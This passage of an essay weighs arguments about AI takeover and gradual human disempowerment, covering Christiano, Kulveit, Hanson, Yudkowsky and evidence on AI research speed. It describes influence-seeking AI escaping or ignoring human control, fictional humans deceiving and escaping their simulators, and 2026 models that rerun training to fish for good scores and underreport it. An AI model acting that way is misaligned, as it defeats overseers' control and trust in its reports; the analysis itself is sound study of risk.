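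Two gaps in the view are harder to close. The first is who would do the controlling. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that supervising AI will take up a growing share of human work, but the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has yet to hear a reason why AI could not manage other AIs as well. In the firm it would have to, because no human staff could read everything the copies wrote. AI would then make up much of the barrier between capability and power. The second gap is military AI, which the 2025 essay leaves out because the subject is secret and needs its own analysis. That omission is reasonable in an essay about the economy but serious in a dispute about takeover, because weapons are the shortest route from capability to power.

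The distinction between capability and power still holds, and it explains why a very clever system with no access is not dangerous in the way that a moderately clever one with free access to a data centre might be. But the events of 2026 weakened the premise that people will keep capability and power apart. One of the richest and most closely watched developers in the world left out safeguards that were available.

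## The case that people would lose through ordinary competition

Safeguards can fail because a developer is careless, as OpenAI was in 2026, or because removing them is profitable. Suppose the hypothetical firm competes with a company whose managers approve every contract. A copy drafts an offer in six minutes, but the rival's offer then waits a day for a manager's signature. If customers prefer the faster offer, the rival must stop requiring the signature or lose those customers. If it stops, people make fewer of the decisions, even though nobody at either company wants to weaken humanity and no AI has outwitted anyone.

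People could lose to AI through ordinary competition even if the sceptics are right that thinkers rarely rule. Presidents are powerful because millions of people accept the authority of their office. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. But Britain had many inventors like him, and together they helped it to outcompete other countries. Firms run by AI could win in the same way, by selling better and cheaper goods, even if no single AI out-thought everybody else.

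### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave the best-known version of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described a failure in two parts, which he called going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang". He thought the alternative picture, in which a malicious machine suddenly seizes power, was probably wrong.

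Christiano expects people to lose control gradually by chasing what they can measure. A campaign can try a thousand ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whichever works, but it cannot find out by trial and error whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants. He expects AI to widen this gap between people's ability to pursue measurable goals and their ability to get what they want. Police forces would reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own shares in ever richer companies, while their advisers misled them into thinking they were changing the world. People would correct the worst measures for a while, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would hand that job to AI with a measurable target as well. A country that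 stopped relying on such AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

There is some historical evidence against this. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has pointed out that since the Industrial Revolution, societies have relied on more and more such measures and pursued them harder, while life has improved. But during that time people could still understand and replace the measures, and Christiano expects people to lose that ability.

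Christiano thought a sudden loss of control could come from AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system seeking influence would score well because doing its job would get it more responsibility. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he worried because influence is useful for many different goals. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to pretend. If influence-seeking systems did spread, they would cooperate for as long as it benefited them. Then a war or a serious cyberattack might set off a chain of failures that people could not repair, and the systems would stop cooperating. People might also lose control quietly, with generals giving an order and finding that the automated army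 ignores it.

Christiano's "whimper" scenario requires only AI that is cheap, plentiful and good at hitting targets, so it applies fully to human-like AI. His "bang" scenario applies less clearly, because its influence-seeking AIs win once they can outthink whoever is monitoring them. People could match the intelligence of human-like AIs, but people would still depend on other AIs for much of the monitoring.

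Delegation would also be hard to reverse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people giving their work to 100 billion AI "employees", a hundred thousand times as many copies as the hypothetical firm has. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to go back.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano gave a much more urgent warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems would be in control, and that even a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. When Patel (2026) asked him about the next year alone in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, he said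 the risk was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

Christiano's 2026 warning partly repeats an old worry. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton both warned that training rewards AI for high scores and not for actually helping people. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says Christiano had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually. But Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, now attributes the near-term danger to rapid acceleration as AI takes over AI research. He told Patel that the resulting systems might be much better than people at almost everything. He had already written in 2019 that very fast progress would look more like the sudden seizure he otherwise doubted. His 2026 warning is therefore weak evidence that AI of roughly human ability would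 displace people through competition.

### Why losing work could mean losing control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose control even if AI never jumped in ability and never plotted against them. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator weakens his own state if he ruins his subjects. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits and used AI for its police and offices could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself.

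Several pressures favor AI over human workers. A company can copy an AI worker in the time it takes to load a file, but a human expert needs years of training. Employers must pay social contributions and minimum wages for people but not for software. Students and employers who expect AI to take over a profession stop investing in its skills, which makes people less competitive sooner. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but the companies that gain most from AI could spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion.

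Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps on dividends or state payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Their co-author David Duvenaud told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people who lived on state payments might have to become full-time activists to get more. He added that they might also have to compete with millions of more appealing virtual beings that the same resources could support, and that the state might eventually come to see keeping a "legacy human" as wasteful.

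AI that could only work remotely could not push people this far by itself. Nurses, builders and soldiers would keep their jobs until robots could replace them, and their wages might rise for a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages grow at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. People could lose influence before then, because much of the work of ministries, banks and newspapers is done on computers.

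The scenario also depends on nobody interrupting it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing while people lose power. In the early years, workers losing their jobs would still have votes, and the state would still need them. A law requiring human approval would bind every company in a country, so being careful would not put a company at a disadvantage to its domestic rivals. Because no such law binds every country, rivalry between states is a better reason than rivalry between companies for thinking that people could not stop the process.

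### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson answered Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He treats Christiano's worry as an agency problem, like the one owners have with managers. The agent may earn an "agency rent", extra pay it can get because of what the employer cannot see, and the employer may get less of what they wanted. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so if AI doubles that value, the losses double too and the employer is still better off. He reads Christiano as claiming that the losses would grow so much faster than the benefits that people would be catastrophically worse off.

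Hanson said he knew of nothing in the large economic literature on agency that supported this. Economists have found that agents cause more trouble when they can hide more, when results are a poor guide to effort, when employers cannot easily replace them, and when agents can coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the losses are usually modest.

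Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing more capable servants, and suspects the child would do better. He accepts that AI may be special in some way, but says those who think so have to make the case. Even if they did, he would not try to solve the problem long before anyone knew what such AI would be like.

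Hanson's list of what makes agents troublesome only partly supports his view. An employer can easily replace one copy with another or with a rival company's model, but a million fast workers can hide a great deal from a slow employer, and copies of one model might find it easy to coordinate. Someone could therefore accept all the research he describes and still expect human-like AI to be an unusually difficult agent because of its speed and numbers.

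Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) answers with examples of real child monarchs who were deposed. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. The chief administrator of the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya deposed its ten-year-old king, Athitayawong, after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where courts and rivals punish betrayal, and that nobody can count on such institutions to restrain powerful AI. A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless children lost their thrones more often than adult rulers did. This is a fair objection to the examples, but it doesn't refute the point about institutions.

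In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson note that most principal-agent models assume courts will enforce any contract. They think this is unrealistic if AI is too powerful for human institutions to punish, but plausible if AIs are about as smart as people. Hanson's argument therefore applies better to human-like AI than to superintelligence. Still, courts might not cope with a million dishonest AI workers, even if they could deal with one.

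The employer in these models also usually understands the situation perfectly, including everything the agent could do. After a long search and conversations with specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the employer reasoned less well than the agent, so economists had hardly studied anyone like Hanson's twelve-year-old. Hanson maintained that such models existed and showed no huge extra losses, but a reader who checked three papers he suggested found no such model in them. Hanson also replied that critics can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that those who think the gap matters should build a model showing that it does.

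Other researchers use the same economics to study AI's dangers. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that real contracts cannot cover every situation, and propose using research on these incomplete contracts to understand AI's aims. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies agency theory to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, including cases where one AI delegates work to another.

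Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. Suppose the world's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, and AI managers keep 2 per cent of people's wealth each year, about what a hedge fund charges. If the AIs save all of it and earn the same return, people would be 17 times richer after a century, but their share of the world's wealth would have fallen from 100 to 13 per cent. Each year's loss is modest, as Hanson expects. Whether people should mind depends on what the AIs do with the other 87 per cent, which agency theory does not cover.

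### Whether property would protect people

In this example the AIs can keep what they take. Hanson grants that if the rules let AIs save, they might eventually control most capital. But he expects the owners of AI to collect most of its earnings, just as slave owners took most of what slaves produced beyond their own subsistence. Christiano agrees that computers will not get rich just by being clever. An AI without legal property would have to take its rent in other forms, such as spare computing power or influence over its owner's decisions.

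Hanson has also long argued that property law would protect people even from AIs richer and more capable than they are. AIs that traded with one another would need secure property and reliable contracts, and if they robbed humans, every AI would have reason to fear being robbed next. Retired people already rely on this kind of protection. Younger workers could easily overpower them but do not take their savings, partly because the workers depend on the same laws.

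The weakness of this argument is that a group can respect property among its own members while taking it from outsiders. The Cherokee had a written constitution and treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Federal troops drove most of them out in 1838 anyway, and thousands died. Congress began dividing up tribal land in 1887, and in under fifty years Native American nations lost nearly two-thirds of what they still held. American property law kept working well for the settlers throughout. The protection Hanson describes would be stronger if people and AIs owned companies together and used the same courts, because AIs could not then easily rob people without harming one another.

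### Workers, horses and landowners

The history of Britain's cotton handloom weavers shows how people can lose out through economic competition, without a war. There were roughly 240,000 of them in the 1820s and only a few thousand by the early 1860s. In Bolton, their weekly earnings fell from more than 20 shillings at the start of the century to about six by the early 1830s. The power loom was not the only cause. Earnings began to fall before it was common, because too many people were entering the trade. Many of the older weavers never recovered, but their children and grandchildren found work in factories, railways and offices, and ordinary British wages rose steadily from about the 1840s. The recovery took a generation or two, and it happened because the new machines and industries still needed workers. Unions helped later, as did the vote, which many urban working men gained in 1867.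 AI that could do almost any computer work would remove many of the alternatives that the weavers' children had.

Horses are the usual comparison for people whose labour nobody needs. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the remaining work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. Their numbers later recovered somewhat because people enjoy riding, but working horses did not come back. Unlike horses, however, people can vote and would begin the competition with AI owning nearly everything.

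British landowners are closer to people in that position. In the 1870s some 7,000 families owned about four-fifths of the land in the British Isles and dominated Parliament. Cheap American grain then cut farm rents, more men gained the vote in 1884, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. The landowners lost their political dominance within about forty years and never recovered it. Many stayed rich, especially those who owned coal or city land or had moved their money into shares. The Duke of Westminster, whose family owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, is still among the wealthiest people in the country.

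Britain's landowners kept their wealth because the businessmen and voters who displaced them mostly wanted to keep the same property laws. Russia's landowners lost their land in 1917, when the new Bolshevik government abolished their ownership without compensation. The British case is roughly what Hanson hopes for, and a good example of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

### What the labour share can show

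If AI were displacing people in this way, workers' share of national income should fall. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that this share has been around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. A narrower measure, which counts only employee pay and benefits, peaked around 1970 and has since fallen to slightly above half of US gross domestic income. It is lower than their figure partly because it excludes self-employed people's earnings.

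That decline does not show that AI is displacing anyone. Most of it came long before AI could do much office work, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The AI boom could also lower the share without replacing any workers, if the profits of chipmakers and other suppliers grew faster than wages.

Employment figures do not yet show mass replacement of workers. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, describes how David Ricardo came to fear in the early nineteenth century that machines would leave everybody unemployed. Machines did take over the jobs he had in mind, but in 2026 a larger share of prime-age Americans had jobs than at any time except 2000. If pay and employment fell in the occupations where AI does most of the work, and growth elsewhere did not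 make up for it, that would be much stronger evidence that people were losing the competition.

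## Whether speed and numbers add up to a new kind of mind

Karnofsky, his critics and the economists all assume that AI could become far faster and more numerous than people and still think roughly as people do. Some writers doubt that AI would think like people for long. Enough speed might let a mind do things no person could follow, and comparisons with human conquerors and competitors would then be of little use. Others think people already have the only kind of general intelligence there is, so AI could have more of it but not a higher kind.

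### Universality

Barak and Edelman use the theory of computing to question whether a higher kind of mind exists. Simple computing devices differ in what they can compute, but a device past a certain threshold is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. A cellular automaton, for example, is a grid of cells that each store a tiny amount of information and follow a fixed rule based on their neighbours. With enough cells it can imitate any computer, and only the resources of the whole grid limit what it can compute, however simple each cell is.

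Barak and Edelman suggest that people passed a similar threshold, and that language, printing and the internet then let them combine their thinking. People have since increased the distances they can measure a trillion-fold, with much the same brains that hunter-gatherers had. Newton's main advantage over Archimedes was that he had more of other people's work to build on. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind could. He thinks a machine could surpass people in speed and memory but not in kind.

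The usual reply is to imagine a fast animal. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a speeded-up dog would reach any human insight in a thousand years of living. A chimpanzee running at a million times normal speed would live through about fifty lifetimes in a day and still not discover physics. But Deutsch could agree with all of this, because the chimpanzee is below the threshold. The example shows that speed alone does not carry a mind across that threshold, but not that another one lies above people, which Barak and Edelman doubt. Nobody has found a higher threshold, though people might be unable to describe one, just as a chimpanzee could not have described the first.

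The phrase "given enough time" can also cover impractically long times. Suppose a problem consists of yes-or-no choices, and a worker tries every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work. The hypothetical firm does as much thinking as 42 million employees, yet by this method it could handle only about 25 more choices than one employee could in the same time. A worker who saw how to skip most of the combinations might handle far more. People would call that worker cleverer, and in practice that cleverness could matter more than any realistic gain in speed. But a fast worker can test many methods, and once somebody finds a good one, anyone can learn it.

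Universality is less reassuring than it sounds, because if only resources matter above the threshold, whoever has the most thinking time, memory and workers has the advantage. Human-like AI would have plenty of all three.

### *That Alien Message*

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, is the best-known illustration of extreme speed. The people of an imaginary Earth see stars flicker in a pattern, one star each second. After about six weeks and four million flickers, the pattern stops for ten years. Physicists and cryptographers work out that the flickers form a picture of a world with different dimensions from their own. They use the next two pictures to learn how objects in that world move.

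Over thousands of years, the humans learn that their universe is a simulation and that the beings who run it are trying to teach them the word "rock". They pretend to be stupid, study the beings' psychology and talk their way onto the beings' internet. Then they trick one of the beings into mixing the contents of some vials that arrive in the post, which assemble themselves into microscopic machines. All this takes humanity half a billion years, but only three days pass for the beings, who suspect nothing.

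To those beings, humanity would look like a higher kind of mind, because a program they were still teaching to talk had mastered their physics and escaped within days. Yet the people inside the program did this by guessing, testing, arguing and waiting, as scientists always have. The story makes a good case that a slow observer could not tell enormous speed from a different kind of intelligence.

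Yudkowsky's point was mainly about evidence. He thought that even Einstein used only a tiny part of what his observations could have taught him, and that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He wrote that "we would think of it" too if our civilisation had ten years to study each frame. Such inferences are possible only for facts that leave some trace in the picture. A film of a falling rock, for example, contains information about gravity but almost none about the person holding the camera.

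The story is weaker evidence about speed alone, because Yudkowsky gives his humans other advantages. Their average IQ is 140, one in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and they already have advanced mathematics. The beings' greatest scientists are about as able as human undergraduates. The humans also keep a secret plan going for millions of years without a serious split, and their machines, designed in simulation, work in the real world.

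The humans in the story also run about 60 billion times faster than the beings outside, living half a billion years in three days, while the firm's workers would get a month of thinking out of the same three days. The gap in total effort is much smaller. A crew of nine runs the story's Earth for most of that time, doing roughly 4.5 billion years of work. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, running at human speed, would do as much in 15 years, but they could not do it as one long chain of discoveries, which the humans in the story depend on.

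### How long a human-like stage would last

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI to pass through the human range quickly. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that intelligence probably has threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but still too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that at first needed much of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand AIs, all smarter than people and thinking thousands of times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares see plenty of room for such gains, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb.

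Barak and Edelman think it is unclear whether AI will ever use energy much more efficiently than people do. If AI improves mainly through more computing power, an AI could not improve much by rewriting its own software and would have to acquire more chips.

Soares also thinks AI could be deadly before it improves itself much, so a long human-like stage would not reassure him. The online essay *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* quotes his view that an early AI might master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understood its own mind.

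The essay then considers a colony of brain emulations, all copied from one gifted person. They could try drugs and surgery on some of the copies and keep whatever made them cleverer. A living genius has only one brain, so experimenting on it would be foolish. According to the essay, Yudkowsky thinks emulated geniuses could "very likely" get far enough this way to start a process in which each improvement made the next one easier. AI copies would find this easier, since they could retrain a copy, test it and delete it if it got worse.

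Whether such a process would speed up or die out depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, as Tom Davidson explained in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. Suppose one AI writes three research papers in three months, and the results double its efficiency, so that two copies can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies will finish in two months, and progress speeds up even though the research has become harder. If it takes eight papers, they will need four months, and progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last. Davidson cited data on image-recognition software in which the effort had slightly less than doubled each time, which would just favour acceleration. He called the data very noisy and warned that they might not apply to more general AI. Waiting for experiments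 could slow progress in either case.

A commenter on the essay objected that it assumes high speed. For decades, computers might run a human-level mind fifty times slower than a person thinks. Someone would probably pay a fortune to train the first such mind long before it could run at a useful speed. The world would then have one slow, very expensive genius instead of a colony.

Davidson allowed for a milder version of this problem. An early AI might need a thousand steps of computation to match one second of an expert's work. In his example, the hardware used for training could perform 40 million steps a second, so it could do the work of 40,000 researchers, at a time when AI companies had hundreds. But each copy might be slow, because a language model produces one token per step. At 60 tokens a second, it would need about 17 seconds to do what the expert did in one. The objection is therefore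 stronger against the claim that AI would be faster than against the claim that it would be more numerous.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

The human-like stage would end soonest if AI could do AI research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for the later stages of training a model, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. It compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, apparently by reusing older methods, while Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

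Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5's notes described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned it. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match it fully, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

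Other tests had similar results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the agents whose research papers reviewers rejected. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. They were bad at abandoning a failing approach and at judging what was worth publishing. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. None found a fundamentally new method, although Fable 5 and its sister model Opus 5 did far better than the others.

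Anthropic's estimates for its own research suggest faster change. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates how much of that research AI performs. By the company's count, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Around 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

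These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's test, because an agent can lead a good deal of research when people choose the projects and check the results, and still fail when it has to do a whole project alone. Research also does not necessarily speed up in proportion to the share of the work AI does. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

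AI's recent progress nevertheless makes it hard to count on a long human-like stage. Clark reports in *Import AI 455* (2026) that in 2022 AI had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and that by early 2026 it had the same chance with a task that would take about 12 hours. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. Davidson's dividing line would matter much more once such a researcher existed, because AI could then increase its own research workforce. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that extreme scenarios of this kind might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

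### An uneven mind

All this assumes that AI will pass through a human-like stage. The AI of 2026 was not very human-like, because it was far better at some kinds of thinking than at others.

Models improved quickly at mathematics in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 88 per cent of the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, a well-known test. In early 2026, Anthropic's older model Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent.

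Yet leading models were poor at learning a card game. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, models with a strategy guide reached only two to three and a half more of the game's 21 objectives than when they took their own notes over ten games. They still reached far fewer than an expert human, who reached about 20. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

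High scores on a mathematics test are not good evidence of a mind beyond human understanding, since mathematicians wrote the problems and already knew the answers. Deutsch could say that AI was reaching ideas people can also reach, as he would expect. But a rival who kept reaching new ideas first would be dangerous even if people could understand each one afterwards.

This unevenness makes a purely human-like AI unlikely. If AI keeps progressing this way, by the time it can do everything a remote worker can, it will probably be far better than any person at mathematics and programming. This doesn't affect Karnofsky's argument, which requires only that AI be at least as good as a capable worker. But the past failures of human rivals become less reassuring, because none of those rivals had such abilities.

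Before AI reaches that standard, the same unevenness could protect people. Karnofsky's copies would have to notice when a plan was failing and change it, which the research agents of 2026 did badly. A human accomplice could partly make up for this weakness, but the copies would then depend on someone who could betray them.

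## What faster thinking can and cannot speed up

Even an AI that noticed every failing plan would spend some of its time waiting for a program to run, a part to arrive or a person to reply. How much sooner it finished a job would depend on how fast it thought and how much of the job was thinking.

### How fast AI thinks

One argument that AI thinks extremely fast compares computer hardware with the brain. A processor's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while a connection between brain cells typically fires one to a hundred times a second. The ratio suggests that AI thinks at least ten million times faster than people.

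*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why clock speed is a misleading measure. A language model works by multiplying large tables of numbers, and on a leading chip of the early 2020s, each multiplication took about 100 microseconds when the chip ran efficiently. A typical model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. Producing one token therefore takes at least 200 multiplications in sequence, or about 20 milliseconds, during which the clock ticks 20 million times. At that rate the model can write only about 50 tokens a second in sequence, although the chips can serve many other users at the same time.

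A commenter on the essay calculated that chips built around a single model could run it about a million times faster than a brain, using roughly 2,400 times as much hardware. The essay's author called this speculative. The commenter thought nobody would build such a machine soon, because slower systems that share hardware earn more money.

Models read and write much faster than people. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) estimates that a model reads a page in a couple of seconds and writes one in about 20 seconds. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, so a 500-word page takes a person two minutes, about 60 times as long. A quick typist types about one word a second, so typing the page takes more than eight minutes, about 25 times as long as the model takes. The speeds of 60 and 180 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents are about 45 and 135 times the typist's.

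Reasoning speed is harder to estimate, because models often need many more tokens than a person would to solve the same problem. Even at 180 tokens a second, GPT-5 would have needed between 9 and 93 minutes for software tasks that take a person an hour, so it could be six times faster than a person or noticeably slower. Newer models may need fewer tokens, and in mathematics they can already be far quicker than people. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 groups of results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

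In 2026, models probably read and write tens of times faster than people. On ordinary software tasks, they reason at speeds ranging from slower than a person to several times faster, and in parts of mathematics they reason much faster. The hypothetical firm's tenfold speed is therefore plausible for some work, but models are not yet close to being a hundred times faster at all work.

### The bottleneck formula

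Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are spent thinking and 20 are spent waiting for experiments and deliveries. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain. The project now takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so faster thinking alone can make it at most five times faster.

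The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that faster thinking can speed up, and s is how many times faster the thinking is. The table shows how many times faster the whole project goes.

| Share of the work that is thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Upper limit |
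|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Extreme speed therefore helps much more in work that is almost entirely thinking. In the 100-day project, going from 10 to 100 times faster thinking saves only about a week. Also cutting the waiting in half would save more time and bring the project down to 10.8 days. That is more than nine times faster than the original, which faster thinking alone could not achieve.

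These limits are less reassuring in a contest. A rival who thinks at human speed still needs 100 days, so the faster side finishes 79 days earlier, even though it spends nearly all its time waiting. That side could also work on other projects while it waits.

### What limits a fast thinker

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do, or that it needs in order to be useful:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and people answer messages at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
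- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anybody to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the need for their consent.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. An AI might invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slow experiment on live animals, or help build an instrument that collects the missing data. But he is imagining a country of geniuses, and the firm's merely competent workers would find fewer shortcuts.

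Human constraints would also affect a hostile AI differently. Amodei notes that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner. A misaligned AI might skip safety trials, licences and the equipment owners' permission. It would then spend less time waiting than an honest laboratory, but it would have to hide what it was doing, which could slow it down.

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks AI could also remove some of the delays in choosing experiments and checking results, since both involve reasoning. But a model cannot work out the result of a measurement that nobody has made, and only an institution can supply legal authority or public trust.

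### Does speed matter outside games?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people are slow and that this helps machines beat them at chess. They call the limitation "irrelevant in most areas" because few jobs require long chains of rapid calculation or very fast reactions. For jobs that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool to handle the fast part, and people stay in charge of the overall system.

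The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road at each step.

The bottleneck formula supports Narayanan and Kapoor on work like driving, which has to wait for events in the physical world. But plenty of work that doesn't need quick reactions still consists mostly of thinking. A company that gets a new computer program in a week has an advantage over one that waits a year, even though neither needs it within a millisecond.

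A fast thinker could also choose fewer and better experiments. Amodei suggests that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments, so the second could focus on the main questions. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Claude designed proteins to bind to chosen targets, and between 22 and 35 per cent of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. To get ten working proteins, a laboratory would need to test about 29 to 45 of Claude's designs, compared with 67 to 100 designs at the typical rate.

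This does not necessarily save much time, because a laboratory can often test many designs in one batch. It does save time if a better first batch makes a second one unnecessary. Claude's success may also be due more to skill than to speed, though a fast worker has time to think longer about each choice.

Longer thinking has limits too. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which a system built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding concepts and finding connections, but the new concepts no longer took it further from where it began. At some point, running another experiment may be more useful than thinking for longer.

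Amodei believes that a shortage of good thinking has delayed many discoveries. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Biologists spent some of those years on experiments to find out how it worked, though, so faster thinking would not have saved all 25.

A fast thinker can also act before others react. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated high-speed trading probably contributed. Regulators then tightened the rules that pause trading after a sudden fall. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the crash as an example of sensible regulation in response to a problem. But the regulation came after the damage, and the crash also shows that speed can matter a great deal outside games and reactors.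 How well institutions could react to faster AI depends partly on whether they have fast AI of their own.

### What happened when work got faster

Software developers adopted AI early, so they offer some of the best evidence on bottlenecks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

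Developers who used all three generations of coding tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180 per cent more changes to programs and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but made only 30 per cent more releases. More new apps also appeared in several online stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

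Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. If the tools made coding 2.8 times faster and releases came 1.3 times faster, the bottleneck formula implies that coding was roughly 36 per cent of the work of producing a release. Even instant coding would then increase releases by just over half. The data cover public projects, so companies' internal software might show a different pattern.

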